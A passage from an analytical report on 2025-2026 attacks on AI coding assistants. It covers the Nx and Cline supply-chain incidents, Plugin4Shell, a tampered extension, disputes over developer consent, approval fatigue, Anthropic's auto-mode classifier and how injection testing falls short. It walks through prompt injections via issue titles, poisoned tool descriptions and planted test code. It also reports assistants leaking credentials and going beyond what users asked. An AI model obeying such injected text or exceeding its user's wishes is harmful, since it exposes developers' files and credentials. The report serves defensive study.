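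It is less clear how much the assistants contributed. In *S1ngularity*, Nx's account of the incident, Strumpflohner says only that the malware tried to use them. The script also collected GitHub and npm credentials with ordinary code, so a victim could lose those without an assistant installed. The leaked repositories therefore don't by themselves show that a model followed the prompt.

Nx's attackers got in through the project's automation, much as Amazon's intruder had. A program that checked pull request titles inserted each title into a command without making it safe, so commands written in a title would run. The attackers used this flaw to steal a GitHub token, which they used to get the token for publishing packages on npm. Snyk adds that the faulty program had been in the project for only five days and was probably written by Claude Code. Strumpflohner notes that Nx already required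 code reviews, but the stolen publishing token let the attackers bypass the release process.

Sources differ on how long the malicious versions were available. Strumpflohner says four hours, while Kurmi and Snyk say a little over five. Snyk's timeline explains the difference. npm removed the packages 4 hours and 12 minutes after the first one appeared, and the response ended more than an hour later, when access to the project's accounts was revoked.

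Recent genuine versions of the packages had provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. The malicious versions lacked it, but npm still installed them because it doesn't require provenance. Nx has since replaced its long-lived publishing token with a system that ties each release to Nx's own build process, and a person must now approve every release.

### The Cline release that installed another agent

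In February 2026, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, lost control of its releases. The suspected way in this time was a prompt injection against an assistant the maintainers used, not one on a customer's machine.

Cline's maintainers used Claude to sort new issues on the project's GitHub page. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, Claude could run commands and edit files, and any GitHub user could trigger it by opening an issue. The researcher Adnan Khan found that instructions in an issue's title could make Claude install an attacker's package. The sorting job also shared a file cache with the job that published new versions each night. An attacker could put altered files there and, when the publishing job used them, steal the credentials for releasing Cline's software.

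Khan disclosed the flaw publicly on 9 February. On 17 February an unknown person published version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line package, which stayed available for about eight hours. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the package installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the machines of everyone who updated during that time.

The thief probably stole the publishing token by the route Khan had described. Plushcap's summary of Cline's own post-mortem traces the incident to the flaw in the sorting job, but SafeDep cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reports that someone else found Khan's test of the flaw before he published it and used it against Cline, which had known about the problem since 1 January. If so, the thief could have had the token before the public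 disclosure. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, the token was still valid when it was used on 17 February. In either case, Cline had had weeks to fix the flaw and replace its credentials.

The damage seems to have been small. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that OpenClaw is not malicious and that the package installed it without starting its background service. Cline's editor extensions were unaffected, and the company revoked the token and released version 2.4.0. But whoever published 2.3.0 could have made it install any other program instead, including one like the Nx malware.

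A model better at ignoring instructions from outsiders could have helped at Cline, where the instructions came in a stranger's issue title. Removing Claude's ability to run commands would have been more reliable, and sorting issues hardly requires that ability. Neither measure would have protected customers once the altered package was on npm, because its installation script ran without involving a model.

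### Plugin4Shell

Developers also extend their assistants with plugins from marketplaces. A plugin's author can change its code after a marketplace has reviewed it, so careful marketplaces pin each plugin to a particular version using a commit hash, a long string calculated from the code. Any change to the code produces a different hash, so an assistant that installs the pinned version should receive exactly the code that the marketplace reviewed.

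On 17 September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in this process, which it found in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini command-line program. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the assistants requested the pinned version but never checked which version had arrived. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, which the assistant would install and report as the reviewed version. The pinned version was still a much better identifier than the one in MCPoison, where Cursor had tied its approval to a name that anyone could reuse.

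AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because assistants can install the altered plugin automatically as an update. The developer must already have the plugin, and the attacker must control its repository, either as its author or by taking it over. These requirements limit the attack, but they are not very hard to meet. AIR's earlier research reported the hijacking of 925 skills, a related kind of add-on, through the repositories behind them.

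The repair is simple. After fetching a plugin, the assistant checks which version it has and stops if the version doesn't match the pin. According to Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, the position on 21 September was as follows:

| Assistant | Status on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix released |
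| Gemini command-line program | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it |

A marketplace can't fully make up for a missing fix. AIR says it could block one form of the attack by accepting plugins only from certain hosting sites, but this would exclude sites that the assistants officially support and wouldn't protect the Gemini program, which has a different form of the same fault.

AIR, which sells a marketplace and a filter for such add-ons, says the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable. That figure reflects how many people use these products, not how many had a plugin whose repository an attacker could control. The company also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem. It may be the first found in the way several assistants fetch their plugins, but the Amazon Q release had shown more than a year earlier that attackers could reach an assistant's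 users through its official distribution.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026 someone placed an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. Cursor reported the same day, in its *Security notice*, that the altered version, 2.1.313, was available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users. Anthropic had not made it, and Cursor found no evidence of tampering with other versions or with Anthropic's official distribution.

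The extension carried ordinary malware that contained no prompt and did not use Claude. It sent the attacker details of the machine, including the user's name, the public IP address and the names, but not the values, of environment variables. It also tried to give the attacker a permanent way to log in. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports both the reconnaissance and the attempted remote connection.

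The remote login failed on most machines because it depended on a system service that only an administrator can turn on, and editors seldom run with administrator rights. Cursor also reports errors in the malicious code, which may have limited the damage, as a syntax error had with Amazon Q. The rest of the malware still worked, so affected machines sent out their details and kept trying to connect to the attacker's server until Cursor had the hosting company take it offline.

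Cursor removed the extension, shut down the whole marketplace, replaced its keys and rebuilt the service before reopening it. These steps suggest that the intruder had broken into the marketplace rather than Anthropic's systems, but the notice does not explain how the intruder got in. Cursor says it checked the other extensions and found none altered.

The malware installs separate scripts that keep running after the user removes the extension. Cursor published tools to remove these scripts and advised affected users to replace any passwords and keys that their machines could reach.

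## Whether the developer's review and consent are enough

A developer can do little about an official update that was altered before it arrived. But in attacks that begin in a project or a web page, the developer usually does something first, such as trusting a folder or approving an edit. Makers of coding assistants have often cited that step when declining to treat a reported problem as a flaw.

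Together, their replies make an argument with three premises: the developer (1) chooses which project to open and trust, (2) can see what the assistant proposes, and (3) can refuse it. If all three hold, the developer bears the remaining risk. Anthropic came closest to stating the whole argument in February 2026, after Wiz reported that Claude Code's approval prompt could show a harmless project file while the edit changed a different one. Wiz quotes Anthropic's reply that this "falls outside our current threat model", because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit.

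### How makers have used the argument

According to Karliner, Cursor told Pillar on 6 March 2025 that users were responsible for the risk from the invisible instructions Pillar had put in rules files. Pillar sent a fuller demonstration the next day, and on 8 March Cursor repeated that it had no vulnerability on its side. GitHub gave a similar answer on 12 March, the day it received the report, saying that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. It added its warning about hidden text seven weeks later.

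AWS has stressed the developer's role in attacks even when fixing a flaw. In *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin dated 7 October, AWS responds to Rehberger's reports about Amazon Q Developer and Kiro, Amazon's AI code editor. It says that some of the attacks require "intentional access to a malicious file" and that another requires the developer to accept an injected suggestion. It also refers customers to its shared responsibility models, which divide security duties between Amazon and its customers.

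But a developer who asks an assistant to search a project doesn't know that one of the files is malicious. AWS also acknowledges that the commands in these attacks could run without confirmation, and that in Kiro this could happen even in Supervised mode. AWS added the missing confirmations in three releases between 17 July and 1 August 2025, before it published the bulletin.

In June 2026 AWS wrote that exploiting a flaw in how Amazon Q starts MCP servers "requires the user to trust the workspace when prompted". Wiz had found no prompt or trust check to stop the servers from starting in an untrusted folder. AWS may have been referring to VS Code's own prompt to trust the folder, and Wiz to the lack of a check in Amazon's extension. Even so, they would disagree about whether declining to trust the folder kept a developer safe. Amazon's fix added a separate approval for a project's servers,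 so the company no longer relies on folder trust alone.

*DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two flaws that let injected text escape Cursor's sandbox and run commands. The text could arrive through an MCP server that the developer had connected for ordinary work. On 23 February 2026 Cursor rejected the reports, saying that its threat model did not cover the misuse of such servers. Ravia's team appealed to Cursor's security staff, who reopened the reports, and Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0. Each flaw later received a severity score of 9.8. Cursor had at first applied the first premise too broadly, since a developer who connects an issue tracker has not chosen to trust everything strangers write in it.

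GitHub's response to a report about Copilot's command-line program is harder to fit into the argument. PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware* describes how text in a project could lead Copilot to run a malicious command without the usual request for approval. GitHub closed the report on 26 February 2026, a day after receiving it. It confirmed the findings but called them "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk", and said it might make the feature stricter later. The developer had no chance to refuse the command, so GitHub must have had another reason for considering the risk small, but it didn't give one in its reply. NVD's *CVE-2026-29783* records that GitHub fixed a different way around Copilot's command check in version 0.0.423, but that doesn't show that it fixed the one PromptArmor reported.

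Makers have also disagreed about the same flaw. AWS, Cursor and Google fixed the misleading approvals that Wiz had also reported to Anthropic. Claude Code changed as well, although the order of events is unclear. In July, Anthropic told Wiz that it had added a warning in version 2.1.32, released nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected, which suggests the warning did not cover the case Wiz tested. By version 2.1.173, Claude Code warned users before such edits to sensitive files.

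According to Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026), Anthropic similarly rejected a report of a related attack, then changed its approval prompt a few weeks later to show the file's real destination. Google and OpenAI declined the same report because the user had explicitly approved the action. Google's position was odd because it had accepted Wiz's report about misleading approvals in Antigravity.

### Where the premises fail

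The first premise failed in MCPoison, where Check Point Research could change a command after the developer had approved it. That premise also requires the software to prompt the developer about trust, which Cursor did not do by default. The second premise failed when Pillar wrote its instructions in invisible characters, so a developer could read the whole rules file without seeing them. The third failed in CurXecute, where, according to Abu, Cursor ran the attacker's command before the developer could reject the edit.

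Cursor has since fixed CurXecute and MCPoison, so neither case proves that asking the developer is useless. But approval protects the developer only if the prompt is accurate, the software waits for an answer, and the approval does not carry over to something new. Wiz found that Windsurf and Amazon Q Developer both saved edits before the developer could decide, so the developer could only undo them. That may be too late if the edited file has already given an attacker access to the machine.

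### What a trusted folder covers

Even when the software waits for the developer's approval, makers and researchers disagree about what the developer has agreed to. Anthropic declined the TrustFall report because, in its view, trusting a folder means consenting to the project's whole configuration, including any MCP servers it starts. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may define consent this way, but argues that developers can't learn from the trust prompt what they are accepting.

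Claude Code's trust prompt was more informative before version 2.1, when it warned that a project's MCP configuration could run code and offered to open the project with its MCP servers disabled. The newer prompt asks whether the developer created or trusts the project, and adds that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". That wording understates the risk, because an MCP server can also reach files elsewhere on the machine.

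Adversa AI compared the trust questions in four command-line assistants when it published TrustFall in May 2026. All four had "yes" selected in advance.

| Assistant | What the trust question told the developer |
|---|---|
| Gemini | Warned about the project's MCP servers and listed them |
| Cursor | Warned about MCP servers without listing them |
| Claude Code | Did not mention MCP servers |
| GitHub Copilot | Did not mention MCP servers |

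Gemini's version showed the developer more information without adding a second prompt, so avoiding too many prompts is a poor reason to leave that information out.

Companies can block a project's MCP servers through central settings that the project cannot override, but few seem to do so. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* quotes Polyakov of Adversa AI as saying the firm has not often seen such settings in use.

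A folder's contents also change after the developer trusts it. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes reports made to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February 2026. In each company's command-line assistant, a later change to a trusted project's configuration could run a new command without another approval. All three companies closed the reports as intended behaviour or as information only. Anthropic argued that trust covers a project's later contents and that teams should rely on code review. OpenAI objected that repeated approval prompts would tire developers, especially if several tools each showed one for the same change.

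Mindgard responds to OpenAI's objection by arguing that this kind of configuration rarely changes, so most developers would seldom see the extra prompt. It adds that people who join a project later benefit from trust the developer gave before they arrived, and that a reviewer can easily miss one changed word in a large update. VS Code already asks again when an MCP server's configuration changes, and Cursor has done so since it fixed MCPoison. These examples make the objection less convincing.

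Asking the developer for consent again would still leave considerable risk. A project also contains tests, build scripts and lists of packages to install, and an attacker who can change its configuration can often change those too. Developers run such files routinely, with or without an assistant. The makers are right that working on a project has long meant letting its code run, and that no editor can guarantee that every future change will be safe. But assistants add more ways to start that code, some of which the developer may not know about.

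### How often developers say yes

Anthropic at first had reason to rely on Claude Code's users. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that most were developers who could read commands and already installed software from untrusted sources several times a week. The company therefore let the assistant read files freely but required approval for edits, commands and network access. Within weeks, people were paying less attention to the approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* adds that frequent requests prevent a developer from starting a large task and leaving it to run.

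Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93 per cent of permission requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97 per cent. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* takes the 93 per cent figure as a sign that human approval is not working as a safety control. The figure alone can't establish that, because most requests are for harmless commands that a careful person would approve too.

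An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

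The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer protecting real files and passwords. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not what for, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic published the results to support replacing these requests, so it had an interest in the outcome. But the artificial setting does not easily explain why the refusal rate fell as testers received more requests.

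Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them for whole tasks, compared with 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. Some plans are surely rejected for their approach to the work rather than their safety, but the difference suggests that people do review proposals when there are few of them and each one matters to the result.

Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have either turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and Anthropic finds that experienced users do so roughly twice as often. Experienced users also interrupt the assistant more, but The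 Decoder describes the difference as small, and interrupting helps only if the user notices the problem in time.

The maker can fairly say that a developer who switches off permission prompts has made a choice. An approval late in a long session is harder to treat as considered consent, because the maker's own study found that by then people refused only about one in 20 dangerous commands. Anthropic rejected Wiz's report in February partly because the user had approved the edit. Six months later, it was replacing such approvals by default because people gave them so readily.

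### Asking less often

It is safer to let an assistant run commands without asking if they run in a sandbox, so makers can use one to ask developers for permission less often. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84 per cent in internal use. Cursor 2 also ran terminal commands in a sandbox without asking, partly to avoid tiring developers. The protection then depends on the sandbox working, and the flaws Ravia found let injected text disable it without an approval prompt.

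Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced as a preview in March 2026, has a language model decide on actions in the developer's place. The assistant can read files and edit ordinary files in the project without a check, on the grounds that developers can review those edits later. The model checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. A fast first stage allows or blocks each action, leaning towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a second stage reasons about the action more carefully and makes the final decision.

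The checking model sees the user's messages and the assistant's proposed actions, but not the files or web pages the assistant has read, so hostile text in them can't reach it directly. Anthropic also hides the assistant's explanations from the checking model because they could persuade it to allow a dangerous action. When an action is blocked, the assistant normally looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval.

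In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a clear improvement for people who had turned all checks off, but arguably worse for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

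By August, Anthropic had evidence that few people review so carefully. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people chose their own mode and may have used each for different kinds of work. Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

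Auto mode checks the actions the model proposes, so it does not replace the trust question for programs that the surrounding software starts directly from a project's configuration. It also depends on the user's messages reliably reflecting what the user wants. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that a classifier would have found nothing unusual in the request because it came from the user, and that only limits on which files and network addresses Claude could reach would have stopped the theft.

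## What pre-release testing measured and what it left out

Anthropic ran that exercise on its own staff. Companies that develop large models also test each new one for resistance to prompt injection and publish some of the results in a system card, a document describing how the model behaved in testing. But many of the attacks of 2025 and 2026 exploited the software around the model, so an assistant can still be open to attack even if its model does well in these tests.

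### Injection tests in system cards

An injection test typically gives the model a task and some tools, places hostile instructions in something a tool returns, and counts how often the model follows them. Results vary widely with the setting, even for one model. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic reported that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. According to VentureBeat, when the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

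The zero result in coding is encouraging for an assistant that only reads and edits code. It is a poor guide for the many coding assistants that also fetch web pages or work in a browser.

Anthropic's later coding results were low but not zero. Digital Applied (2026), reviewing the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives a success rate of 0.41 per cent for adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes its approach after seeing how the model responds. The rate for the older Opus 4.8 was 2.09 per cent. Anthropic places Mythos 5 between two older models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on its coding safety tests. Opus 4.8 did worse than the earlier Opus 4.6, which had scored zero. Anthropic may have made the attacks harder between cards, in which case figures from different cards are not comparable.

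OpenAI's attack program, GPT-Red, writes direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the instructions of OpenAI or of the company running the service, and indirect attacks, in which the hostile text sits in outside content. Only the indirect attacks resemble a poisoned repository. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks but did worse when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the share of indirect attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, which means that failures fell from about one in 27 to one in 476.

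OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train and to test its models. A model could become very good at resisting GPT-Red without becoming equally good at resisting a person with a new idea, so it helps that OpenAI also worked with the security company Gray Swan on separate tests. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models scored too high for the tests to show further progress.

When models resist nearly all the attacks in a test, it may only be because the attacks are weak. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests models on office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark in which attacks have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells security services, so it has an interest in making that claim. If the claim is right, a perfect score for the same model on another benchmark would have been misleading.

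These cards all appeared in 2026, after Cursor, Microsoft and Amazon had fixed their best-known flaws of 2025, so they can't show how the models of that time would have scored. They do show what this kind of test covers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes "pre-deployment evaluations" of a model, which may later run inside many different products. Anthropic did test Sonnet 5 on cyber-related cases in Claude Code, but those tests measured whether the model refused malicious requests from its user, whereas in the attacks on coding assistants the user is the victim.

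### GitHub's study of Copilot

GitHub came closer to testing a whole product. In August 2025 it published a study of Copilot in VS Code by its researcher Michael Stepankin. He considered what could happen when a developer asks Copilot about a public issue or pull request containing hostile instructions. The Stack reports that the attacker could obtain access tokens or private files, or run code on the developer's machine, without any confirmation. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted Stepankin's test attacks best of the models he tried, but he could still trick it reliably.

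His most useful finding was that the VS Code tool that let Copilot open local websites for testing without asking the developer would also open outside websites. An injected instruction could therefore make Copilot put a token into a web address and send it to an attacker without the developer seeing anything. No test score for Claude Sonnet 4 could have revealed this flaw, because it was in which addresses the tool accepted.

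VS Code now asks for confirmation before reading or writing files outside the project, and it lets developers choose which tools the model may use. Stepankin recommended running Copilot in a container or on a separate cloud machine. He tested the product thoroughly, but developers were already using it when he published his study.

Cursor's and AWS's advisories on the flaws of 2025 and 2026 describe the flaws and their fixes, but not what the companies tested before release. Cursor, AWS and GitHub may all have tested extensively in private. If they did, either the tests missed these flaws or the companies released the products despite finding them.

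Anthropic is a partial exception, because its published tests of auto mode used real actions and sessions from Claude Code. But auto mode checks only the actions the assistant proposes, so the tests could not have covered commands Claude Code starts directly from a project's settings.

### Poisoned code in build and test files

Academic researchers have published more about how whole assistants behave in a hostile project. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the danger depends on what the developer asks for. They planted code in 20 real open-source projects across four programming languages. The code would send a system file to a server they controlled, and it sat either directly in a build or test file or in a separate script that the file ran. They assumed an attacker who could change anything in the project, through a pull request or a stolen account,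 but did not know what the developer would ask for.

The researchers then ran an assistant 1,920 times, each time giving it one of four common tasks, worded in one of four styles, and one of three sets of skills and rules. The assistant could always act without approval. The main experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4, and its results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Planted code sent the file | Assistant warned the developer |
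|---|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

Zhu and colleagues put the difference between tasks at up to 4.5-fold, although the highest and lowest rates here differ by a factor of 5.3. They argue that the request changes how the assistant treats a file. In one project, an assistant asked to install the software inspected the build file and flagged a suspicious entry before running anything. When asked to run the tests in the same project, it read the poisoned test file and kept fixing and rerunning the tests without comment. Among runs in which the assistant had read the planted file, the attack succeeded in 51.3 per cent of those for testing and 26.4 per cent of those for installation.

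The same figures imply that about one in six of the successful attacks during testing happened without the assistant having read the planted file. The assistant ran the tests, which ran the planted code, so being able to recognise hostile text would not have helped it in those cases. In one place Zhu and colleagues call their benchmark a prompt-injection benchmark, but the planted material was ordinary code with no instructions to the model. The attack is closer to the booby-trapped project that 0DIN built for Claude Code than to a poisoned rules file.

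Adding security rules to the prompt made the assistant warn developers more often but barely changed how often attacks succeeded. The success rate was 22.3 per cent with the rules and 22.6 per cent with no skills or rules. The warning often came after the code had already run. The researchers recommend that the surrounding software stop the task as soon as the model gives a warning.

Very short, vague requests lowered the attack success rate from 25.8 to 20.5 per cent, and the paper gives two conflicting explanations. One is that a vague request makes the assistant explore more and come across the poisoned file. The other, based on a pair of runs in one project, is that the assistant does less and stops before it reaches the planted code. The second is more convincing, because vague requests also led to slightly fewer warnings and to fewer completed tasks. Because fewer tasks were completed,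 developers would gain little by making their requests vaguer.

Running tests was also the most dangerous task for Codex with GPT-5.5, for the open-source assistant OpenCode with GPT-5.4, and for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, which was the most resistant combination. When both used the same model, Codex did worse than OpenCode, so some of the difference must come from the software.

Zhu and colleagues left MCP servers, permission policies, editor integrations and every mode in which a person approves actions out of the benchmark. Their reason, a fair one, was that such features are hard to standardise across products. But those are the features that failed in Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code. The researchers tested Codex 0.130.0, which came before the release that fixed the GitSpawn flaw in how Codex handled a project's Git settings. They planted nothing in those settings, so the benchmark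 could not have exposed the flaw.

### Seven tools and a malicious server

For *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), Huang, Huang and Milani Fard connected seven products to their own malicious MCP server in November 2025. Five were coding assistants (Claude Code, Cursor, Cline, Continue and Google's Gemini command-line program). The other two were Claude Desktop, which is a general assistant, and Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows.

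The server offered tools that looked ordinary, such as one for adding two numbers, but hid hostile instructions in the descriptions that the model reads. This is known as tool poisoning. The four attacks were attempts to read private files, log the user's activity, create a link with a disguised destination, and download and run a script. The researchers judged each result safe, partial or unsafe.

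Of the 28 results, 16 were safe, seven partial and five unsafe. Four of the unsafe results were Cursor's. In the file-reading attack, it passed the contents of two private files to the server. The user had approved the action, but saw only a request to add numbers and no warning of the risk. The fifth was Cline's, because it would download and run a script from any address that did not look suspicious. Huang and colleagues still rank Cline as one of the two most secure products, which a developer worried about arbitrary code execution would find hard to accept.

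The comparison can't show how much of Cursor's poor result was due to its software, because Cursor ran its default selection of models while three of the others used only Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among those three, Claude Desktop and Continue refused to read the private files, while Claude Code was only partly protected. That suggests the software matters, but the paper gives one verdict for each attack and no success rates, so chance may also have contributed. Some safe verdicts had little to do with security. For example, Claude Code and Gemini passed the link test because the researchers treated a terminal as unable to display disguised links.

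Huang and colleagues discuss MCPoison and the wider danger of tools that turn malicious after approval, but the server in their experiment was malicious from the start. They assessed sandboxes from the products' documentation without testing them. Their procedure began with setting up the connection to the server, which comes after a developer opens an unfamiliar project. They used Claude Code 2.0.25, which predates the version in which Anthropic fixed the flaws that let some project settings run code before the trust question, but their tests started too late in the process to detect those flaws.

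### What a low success rate means

An attack that rarely succeeds on one attempt can be likely to succeed at least once over many. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance is about 63 per cent after 100 attempts. If *p* is GPT-6 Astra's average failure rate of 0.21 per cent, the chance is about 19 per cent after 100 attempts and 88 per cent after 1,000.

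Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are harder to hijack than others and wording that fails once will often fail again. The formula therefore overestimated the effect of repeated attempts on Opus 4.6. From a success rate of 17.8 per cent for one attempt, it predicts 86 per cent after ten attempts and near certainty after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, which is still more than four times the rate for one attempt.

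The 0.41 per cent rate published for Fable 5 came from tests with 200 attempts per scenario, and its meaning also depends on what it counts. If it is the share of attempts that succeeded, and attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 56 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts at a scenario. The model was very resistant if the rate is instead the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded.

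An attacker can reach many developers by publishing one poisoned file, without repeated attempts against any one of them. If 5,000 developers' assistants read the file and each has a 1 per cent chance of following its instructions, the attacker can expect 50 victims. If most of the developers use the same model with the same settings, the outcomes may be correlated. The expected number would still be 50, but the actual number could be far higher or close to zero.

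An attacker can exploit a flaw in the software around the model every time the conditions for it are present. In the MCPoison attack, Cursor ran the replacement command whichever model the developer used, so a more resistant model would not have prevented this. The Copilot auto-approve attack depended on both the model and the software. The model first had to obey the hostile text and edit the settings, so a more resistant model would have made the attack rarer. After that edit, VS Code turned off its confirmations every time.

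### The test each incident needed

The table shows which assumption failed in each of the main incidents and what test could have exposed the failure. The third column refers to a test like those in the system cards, in which a model receives hostile text and the tester records whether the model obeys. The answers rely on hindsight.

| Incident | Assumption that failed | Could a model-level injection test have revealed it? | Test that could have |
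|---|---|---|---|
| Rules File Backdoor | Developers know what their rules files contain | Yes, with the text in a rules file | Hide instructions in a rules file, then inspect and run the resulting code |
| AGENTS.md in Downloads | Whoever uses a folder chose its instruction files | Partly | Start the assistant in a folder with an instruction file nobody chose |
| Copilot auto-approve | Only the developer changes settings | Partly | Make every edit the assistant may make, then check that approval still works |
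| CurXecute | An edit has no effect until the developer accepts it | Partly | Propose a new MCP server, reject it and see whether anything started |
| MCPoison | An approved server stays the same | No | Approve a server, change its command and reopen the project |
| Claude Code project settings | Settings wait for the trust question | No | Leave the question unanswered and record every program and network request |
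| Amazon Q MCP servers | A project's servers need no separate approval | No | Open a project that lists an unknown server |
| GitSpawn | Background use of Git is harmless | No | Open a copied folder with hostile Git settings |
| Miasma | A trusted folder stays safe | No | Add a start-up entry after trusting the folder |
| Amazon Q wiper prompt | An official release contains only the maker's code | No | Let an outsider's pull request try to steal the build token |
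| Nx malware | Whoever starts the assistant acts for the developer | Partly | Start the assistant from another program with its checks off |
| Cline release (suspected route) | An assistant that can run commands may safely read strangers' issues | Yes | Submit hostile issue titles and trace what the job can reach |
| Plugin4Shell | The plugin that arrives is the one requested | No | Return a different version and see whether installation stops |
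| Altered Claude Code extension | A marketplace delivers what the publisher uploaded | No | Replace an extension in a test marketplace and see whether the editor accepts it |

An injection test could have revealed two of the 14 failures and part of four more. In those four, it would have shown that the model followed the text or the request, but not why doing so was so damaging. For example, a tester who saw Copilot's model edit a settings file would also have needed to know that VS Code applied the change immediately to understand the harm.

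### Testing the software without the model

Makers could find most of the software failures without a language model. A tester can replace the model with a short script that always proposes the most dangerous edit or command available, then check whether the surrounding software stops it. This assumes the worst about the model, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* advises designers to do. It also takes fewer runs, because one is usually enough to show whether an editor asks for approval before changing a settings file, while an injection test needs hundreds of attempts to estimate a success rate.

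A test's result can depend on which files are in the project at the start. According to Cursor's account of CurXecute, the editor asked for approval before changing an existing MCP configuration but not before creating a new one. A tester using a typical project with a configuration already in place would have seen the approval request and recorded a pass, but the same test in an empty folder would have failed. Zhu and colleagues planted all their hostile files before the assistant started, so their benchmark does not cover files that appear during the work, or cases like 0DIN's, where the harmful command came from the internet only when a setup script ran.

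Tests also need to continue after the developer gives approval. Most experiments last for one session, in which only the assistant changes the project. MCPoison and Miasma depended on someone else changing the project later. A maker could test for this by approving a server or folder, altering it in several ways and reopening it, but it would first have to decide what should happen. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told Mindgard that running a trusted project's changed configuration was intended or not a security flaw. By that standard the software would pass the test, and the disagreement would be about its design.

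### Attackers who can publish

The system cards and the two academic benchmarks give the attacker different amounts of power. In OpenAI's indirect tests, the attacker controls some outside content, while Zhu and colleagues let the attacker change any file in the project. Neither tests an attacker who can publish a new version of the assistant itself.

A test of the model's willingness to delete files might have shown whether it would refuse the Amazon Q intruder's wiper prompt, but not that an outsider could get the prompt into a release. To find that out, Amazon would have had to test its build system, for example by opening a pull request from an account with no privileges and trying to read the build's access token from memory. The researchers who reported the weakness to AWS found it by examining CodeBuild, a build service that an assistant's developers might never have thought of as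 part of their product.

### Harm that appears later

Many tests stop when the assistant finishes its task. The script in Pillar's web page and the commands that Liu and colleagues got assistants to write into source code can both do their damage later, so a test that records only what the assistant does during the session would classify them as harmless.

Zhu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if their server received the stolen file during the run. This gives a clear result, but some of the low success rates understate the risk. When the assistant was fixing a bug, the planted code neither ran nor drew a warning in at least 90 per cent of cases. Unless the assistant had silently removed the code, it was still there, and another developer could have triggered it later by running the tests.

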